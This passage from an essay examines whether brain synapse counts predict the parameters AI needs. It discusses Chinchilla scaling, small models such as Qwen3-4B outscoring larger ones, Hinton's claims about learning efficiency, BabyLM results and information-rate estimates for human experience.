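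Their lowest figure, 10^15 parameters, allows ten per synapse. The middle one, 10^18, allows 10,000, and the highest, 10^21, allows 10 million. The network that imitated a single cortical neuron used dozens of parameters per synapse, and even that was an upper bound. It could support a total of a few times 10^15, but not 10^18 or 10^21.

A more basic problem is that the brain can only show how many synapses are enough for intelligence. About 10^14 are enough when evolution has arranged them and a lifetime of experience has adjusted them. Showing that so many are necessary would require evidence that smaller systems can't do the same things. The complexity of neurons doesn't change this. If matching each synapse takes ten parameters, then 10^15 parameters are enough to reproduce what a brain does, but a different design might need far fewer. The forecast for vision went wrong by treating the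 size of one working system as the size that any other would need.

The brain may have more synapses than an artificial system would need, because it can't copy a learned weight from one place to another, must keep working as cells die, and has to learn while keeping a body alive. On the other hand, the human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, so natural selection would probably have removed a large surplus of synapses if they had brought no benefit. Most of them therefore probably help somehow. This is evidence about what a brain made of living cells needs, but much weaker evidence about what computer chips need, because chips face different limits.

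### When smaller models win

Language models give the clearest evidence that size alone doesn't determine ability, because researchers can train several on similar tasks and change one thing at a time. Larger models usually do better when everything else stays the same. In 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, studied how size affects performance when only the computing budget stays the same.

Training a dense model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each training token. A fixed amount of computation can therefore train either a larger model on fewer tokens or a smaller one on more. DeepMind trained Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. It later used about the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, which had a quarter as many parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, compared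 with 60% for Gopher. Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb for getting the best model from a given amount of training computation.

By that rule, most of the famous models of the time were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. A dense model with 100 trillion parameters would need 2 quadrillion tokens and almost four million times the computation used to train GPT-3. If it were trained on far fewer tokens, its parameter count would be a misleading guide to its ability.

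The rule covers only the cost of training. A company that expects millions of users also cares about the cost of running the model, so it may train a small one for far longer than is optimal under the rule. Alibaba did this in 2025 with Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters and was trained on about 36 trillion tokens. It scored higher on MMLU than PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that Google had released three years earlier.

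| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 44% |
| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 60% |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 67.5% |
| PaLM (2022) | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 | 69% |
| Qwen3-4B (2025) | 4 billion | 36 trillion | 9,000 | 73% |

The smallest model in the table has the highest score, with 1/135 as many parameters as PaLM. Training on more text explains only part of this. Developers had also learned to choose better training text, and larger models generated much of the newer text. Some of the exam's questions and answers had probably also spread online by 2025, which would inflate the newer model's score.

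Size still limits how many separate facts a model can hold. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, Qwen3-4B could store about a gigabyte of facts and PaLM about 135 gigabytes. A small model can do well on an exam about widely taught subjects and still lack room for obscure names and dates. Synapse counts may therefore be a better guide to how much a system can remember than to how well it reasons.

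The strongest models of late 2026 can prove conjectures that had been open for decades and finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They are still less dependable than good professionals in open-ended work, where part of the job is deciding what matters. Their developers don't publish parameter counts, so outsiders can't tell how much of this ability came from size and how much from better data and longer training.

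## What follows from Hinton's point that chatbots know more with fewer connections?

Geoffrey Hinton has drawn different lessons from the gap between parameters and synapses. In an interview from the time of GPT-3, reposted on downes.ca, he said that the model was a thousand times smaller than the brain and called for a "massive increase in scale". By 2023, chatbots knew far more than any person with far fewer connections than a brain, and he took the same gap as a sign that they might learn better than people do. This later argument is about how much knowledge the learning algorithm, the procedure that adjusts the connections, can store in each one.

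### From handwritten digits to chatbots

Modern networks learn by backpropagation, an algorithm that calculates how each weight should change to reduce the network's error. It starts from the error at the output and uses calculus to work backwards through the layers, finding all the changes at once. Nudging each weight separately and checking whether the answer improves would take a billion checks for every small step in a network with a billion weights. Hinton helped introduce backpropagation and has spent years asking whether the brain could do something similar.

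In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2022), a conversation with the psychologist Stephen Hanson, Hinton discussed an old rule of statistics that a model should have fewer parameters than there are bits in the data. Otherwise it can memorise its examples, including their chance details, and fail on new ones. The brain seems to break this rule. Hinton counted each fixation, the brief rest of our eyes on one spot, as one training example. A lifetime contains about 10 billion fixations, so a brain with 100 trillion synapses has 10,000 for each example.

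Hinton tried a similar ratio on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 small images of handwritten digits. At 10,000 parameters per image, a network would have 600 million. He used roughly half a billion, and the network still worked. He reasoned that such a large network very quickly gets every training image right, which leaves backpropagation almost no error to correct, so learning stops before the network begins to fit chance patterns in the data. He also said he would like a fuller explanation, since the same network could have memorised images with random labels.

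A year later, in May 2023, Hamilton's *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter* (2023) reported an early version of Hinton's argument comparing brains with chatbots. Hinton put the technology behind ChatGPT at 500 billion to a trillion connections, said that GPT-4 knew "hundreds of times more" than any single human, and suggested that it might have a "much better learning algorithm". The best-known version is in CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023), where he said that a chatbot knows far more in its trillion connections than a person does in 100 trillion, which suggests "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections".

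Hinton has given another reason why chatbots know so much. Identical copies of a network can read different texts and then average their weights, according to his abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* of June 2025. Suppose one copy's text would raise a certain weight by 0.03 and another's would lower it by 0.01. Averaging raises the weight by 0.01 in both copies, so each learns something from text it never read. Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), a summary of his January 2026 lecture in Hobart, gives the example of 10,000 copies that each read a different part of the internet. Two copies can share a billion bits this way, while a spoken sentence carries about 100. People can't average their synapses, because no two brains have the same wiring.

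In February 2026, Hinton told StarTalk (2026) that a person has 100 trillion connections but lives for only about 2 billion seconds, while a large language model has about a trillion connections and thousands of times more experience. Backpropagation is very good at packing a lot of knowledge into few connections, whereas a brain needs to learn as much as it can from each experience. He called these "slightly different problems" and saw the difference as one reason to think the brain may not use backpropagation. That reason is weaker than it sounds, because backpropagation successfully trained his own digit network, which had thousands of parameters per example.

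### Does knowing more mean learning better?

The 2023 argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A large chatbot has about a trillion connections, and a person has about 100 trillion.
2. The chatbot knows far more than the person.
3. Therefore the chatbot probably has a better way of getting knowledge into its connections.

Hinton's premises are reasonable. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters suggest that he has the right order of magnitude for a chatbot's connections, and no person knows as many written facts as a chatbot. His conclusion follows only if people and chatbots had similar opportunities to learn, and if a shortage of connections is what limits how much a person knows.

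Chatbots learn from far more language than people do. *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026), an essay from the research company Q Labs, puts the amount at about 200 million tokens for a person and 30 trillion for a large model, or 150,000 times as many. Listening to 30 trillion tokens at 160 words a minute would take more than 250,000 years. If the model knows 5,000 times as much as the person, it has learned only a thirtieth as much per token.

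Pooling is possible because a network can be copied exactly, and it explains how a model gets through so much text in months. But it explains little about how much the network learns from each sentence, because a single machine could in principle read the same text and learn about as much, only far more slowly.

Much of the brain also does other work, such as seeing and controlling the body. But even if only a tenth of a person's synapses were available for facts, that would be 10 trillion, ten times the number of connections in Hinton's chatbot.

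A stronger objection is that a person's synapses store far fewer facts than they could. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated from experiments on how much people retain that an adult remembers around 10^9 bits. That is one bit for every 100,000 synapses, although a synapse can probably hold at least 2 bits. A trillion-parameter model that stores 2 bits per parameter could hold about 2,000 times Landauer's figure, which fits Hinton's statement that chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person.

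People may take in too little information to fill their brains, which would explain Landauer's estimate more simply than inefficient storage would. Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human behaviour uses only about 10 bits a second. A skilled typist, for example, copies about ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. A memory champion who learned the order of 52 shuffled cards in 12.74 seconds took in 226 bits, or about 18 a second.

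A person who took in 10 bits a second for 2 billion seconds, without ever sleeping or forgetting, would learn 2 × 10^10 bits, or 0.0002 bits for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses. Filling every synapse with 2 bits would take more than 600,000 years. No learning algorithm could fill a brain with facts at this rate, so a low ratio of facts to synapses isn't evidence that the brain's algorithm is bad.

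Landauer counted what people can remember, which leaves out much of what they learn without noticing, including how to see and move. Zheng and Meister doubt that unconscious learning adds much information. They discuss experiments in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. The kittens saw edges within a range of about 40 degrees of orientation instead of the usual 180, and learning that narrower range takes only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. But the brain may have to change a great many synapses to record those 2 bits, because it can't reuse the same ones across the visual field.

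Hinton's figures show that backpropagation can store more facts per connection than a person ever does, but not that it would learn more than a person from the same experience.

### What would a fair test be?

A fair test of the learning algorithm would give people and networks the same material and compare what they learned. The closest approximation is the BabyLM challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023. In its main track, entrants train language models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old has heard and read. On the competition's tests, which mostly cover grammar and language understanding, the best entries in the first year outscored models trained on trillions of words.

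The winning design in 2024 combined two common training tasks, predicting the next word and filling in missing ones. Scores tended to rise with the amount of computation used in training, even though the amount of text was limited. No entry beat the organisers' baseline models in a separate track for models that learned from images as well as words.

These results suggest that a network can learn a lot of grammar from about as much language as a child encounters. They are less relevant to Hinton's claim, which is about knowledge of the world, because a model can't learn many facts from text that doesn't contain them. The comparison with children is also imperfect because a child learns from sights, sounds and other people's reactions, and starts with a brain that evolution has shaped for learning. A model also has the advantage of being able to read the same text many times.

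Vegesna and colleagues think people are about a million times more sample-efficient than AI, meaning that people learn far more from the same amount of data. Even if that figure is much too high, a large advantage would still mean that the brain is better at learning from little experience, which Hinton described in 2026 as the brain's task.

### How much experience does a brain get?

Whether a brain has little experience for its size depends on the unit we use to measure experience. The table assumes 100 trillion synapses and a lifespan of 2 billion seconds.

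| Unit of experience | Amount in a lifetime | Synapses per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Token of language | 2 × 10^8 | 500,000 |
| Second of life | 2 × 10^9 | 50,000 |
| Eye fixation | 10^10 | 10,000 |
| Bit used in behaviour | 2 × 10^10 | 5,000 |
| Bit sent by the eyes | 2 × 10^16 | 0.005 |

The ratio is reversed in the last row, which has 200 bits of visual data for every synapse. The figure for the eyes comes from *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (2006), in which Koch, McLean and colleagues showed films of natural motion to guinea pig retinas and recorded the ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Depending on their type, the cells sent an average of 6 to 13 bits a second, which comes to about 875,000 bits a second for all 100,000 cells. A human retina has about ten times as many ganglion cells, so it would send close to 10^7 bits a second. This estimate is probably too high because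 it treats the cells as independent, although neighbouring cells send some of the same information.

Other estimates vary widely. *The restless brain* puts the flow out of the retina at 10^6 bits a second, of which only 10^4 reach the layer of the visual cortex that receives input from the eyes. Zheng and Meister allow up to 10^8 for the optic nerve and more than 10^9 for the light-sensitive cells of one eye. Above the break-even point of 50,000 bits a second, a lifetime of vision contains more bits than the brain has synapses. The estimates for the optic nerve are well above that point, and the estimate for the visual cortex is below it.

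A chatbot's training text can be converted to bits in the same way. A token of English is about four characters long, so at one bit per character, 30 trillion tokens contain 1.2 × 10^14 bits. That is 120 bits for each of a trillion parameters, not far from the 200 bits per synapse that the eyes supply. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the figure for text excludes whatever a reader could have predicted, while much of what the eyes send is repetitive. Even so, Hinton's contrast between brains with little experience and models with a lot depends on measuring experience in seconds or words rather than bits.

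The best unit depends on what the brain learns from. In Hinton's digit experiment, the correct answer for each image was one of ten digits, which is 3.3 bits of instruction. A language model is trained to predict every token, so all of its text serves as instruction. If a brain learns by predicting what it will see next, much of what the eyes send could be useful for training. If it learns mainly from whether its actions succeed, it gets far less information. As Hinton told StarTalk, nobody knows how the brain gets the information it needs to decide which connections to strengthen.

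### Treating the ratio as a recipe

Vegesna and colleagues use the ratio of parameters to tokens as a guide to building better AI. They count each synapse as one parameter, so a person has 100 trillion parameters for 200 million tokens, or 500,000 per token. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model has one parameter for every 20 tokens. The two ratios differ by a factor of 10 million, and they conclude that today's networks are "way too small, by *seven* orders of magnitude". A network trained on 30 trillion tokens at the human ratio would have 1.5 × 10^19 parameters.

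This argument compares all of a person's synapses with only the verbal part of that person's experience. It also assumes that the number of connections should grow in proportion to the data, but someone who reads twice as much as a neighbour doesn't need a brain twice the size, and everyone's ratio of synapses to words falls as they get older. Even if people learn efficiently, the ratio may not be the reason, since a brain differs from a language model in many other ways.

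The company's experiments addressed a more modest question: how best to use extra computation when the supply of text is fixed. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) used models with 30 to 398 million parameters, trained on 25 to 400 million tokens, usually with 2 to 64 passes over the same text. A network trained on the same text too many times starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting new text, and this happens sooner in larger networks.

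Baron and colleagues used two remedies. One is weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero during training, so only weights that are consistently useful stay large. The team tested 110 combinations of data, model size and number of passes, and found that larger models and more passes need stronger decay. Doubling the number of passes, for example, raises the best setting by almost 60%. The other remedy is to average the predictions of several separately trained networks, called an ensemble. Different networks tend to make different mistakes, which partly cancel out.

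With 100 million tokens of text, an earlier recipe without these remedies reached its best loss, 3.35, at 10^19 operations and then got worse with more computation. Loss measures how badly a model predicts new text. The new recipe reached 3.27 with the same computation and less than 3.20 with ten times as much. The drop from 3.35 to less than 3.20 reduced the model's uncertainty from the equivalent of choosing among 28 equally likely tokens to choosing among 24 or 25. This shows that models far larger than the Chinchilla rule recommends can be useful when text is scarce, but the improvement is tiny compared with a millionfold gap in sample efficiency.

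The quadrillion parameters in the essay's title come from extrapolating these results to 5 trillion tokens and 10^29 operations. At that scale, the formula gives a recommended size of about 1.7 quadrillion parameters, nearly 7,000 times what Chinchilla would give. The dataset would be 12,500 times larger than any in the experiments, and the computation would be a billion times that of the largest test and about 300,000 times what it took to train GPT-3. Baron and colleagues had checked their predictions of loss only up to 12 times the computation used to fit the formula. Even at this scale, the result is about 350 parameters per token, less than a thousandth of the human ratio.

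The total also includes the parameters of every network in the ensemble. Baron and colleagues worked out how best to use increasing amounts of computation on 100 million tokens. The recommended size of each network rose at first and then levelled off, and the extra computation went into training more networks. They treat adding networks as very different from enlarging one, because a larger network memorises sooner, while an ensemble usually reduces memorisation. A collection of separate networks is a poor match for a brain, whose synapses belong to one connected system.

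In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), the independent writer Gwern makes a related proposal to train extremely large networks on small, varied and carefully filtered datasets, changing the weights in unusually big steps. Gwern expects such a network to perform poorly until late in training and to memorise little, but eventually to generalise much as people do. One suggested test is to train models with several trillion parameters for relatively few steps and then try them on arithmetic and on images designed to fool them. Gwern rates the idea as "unlikely" to be right, but gives it the highest possible score for importance.
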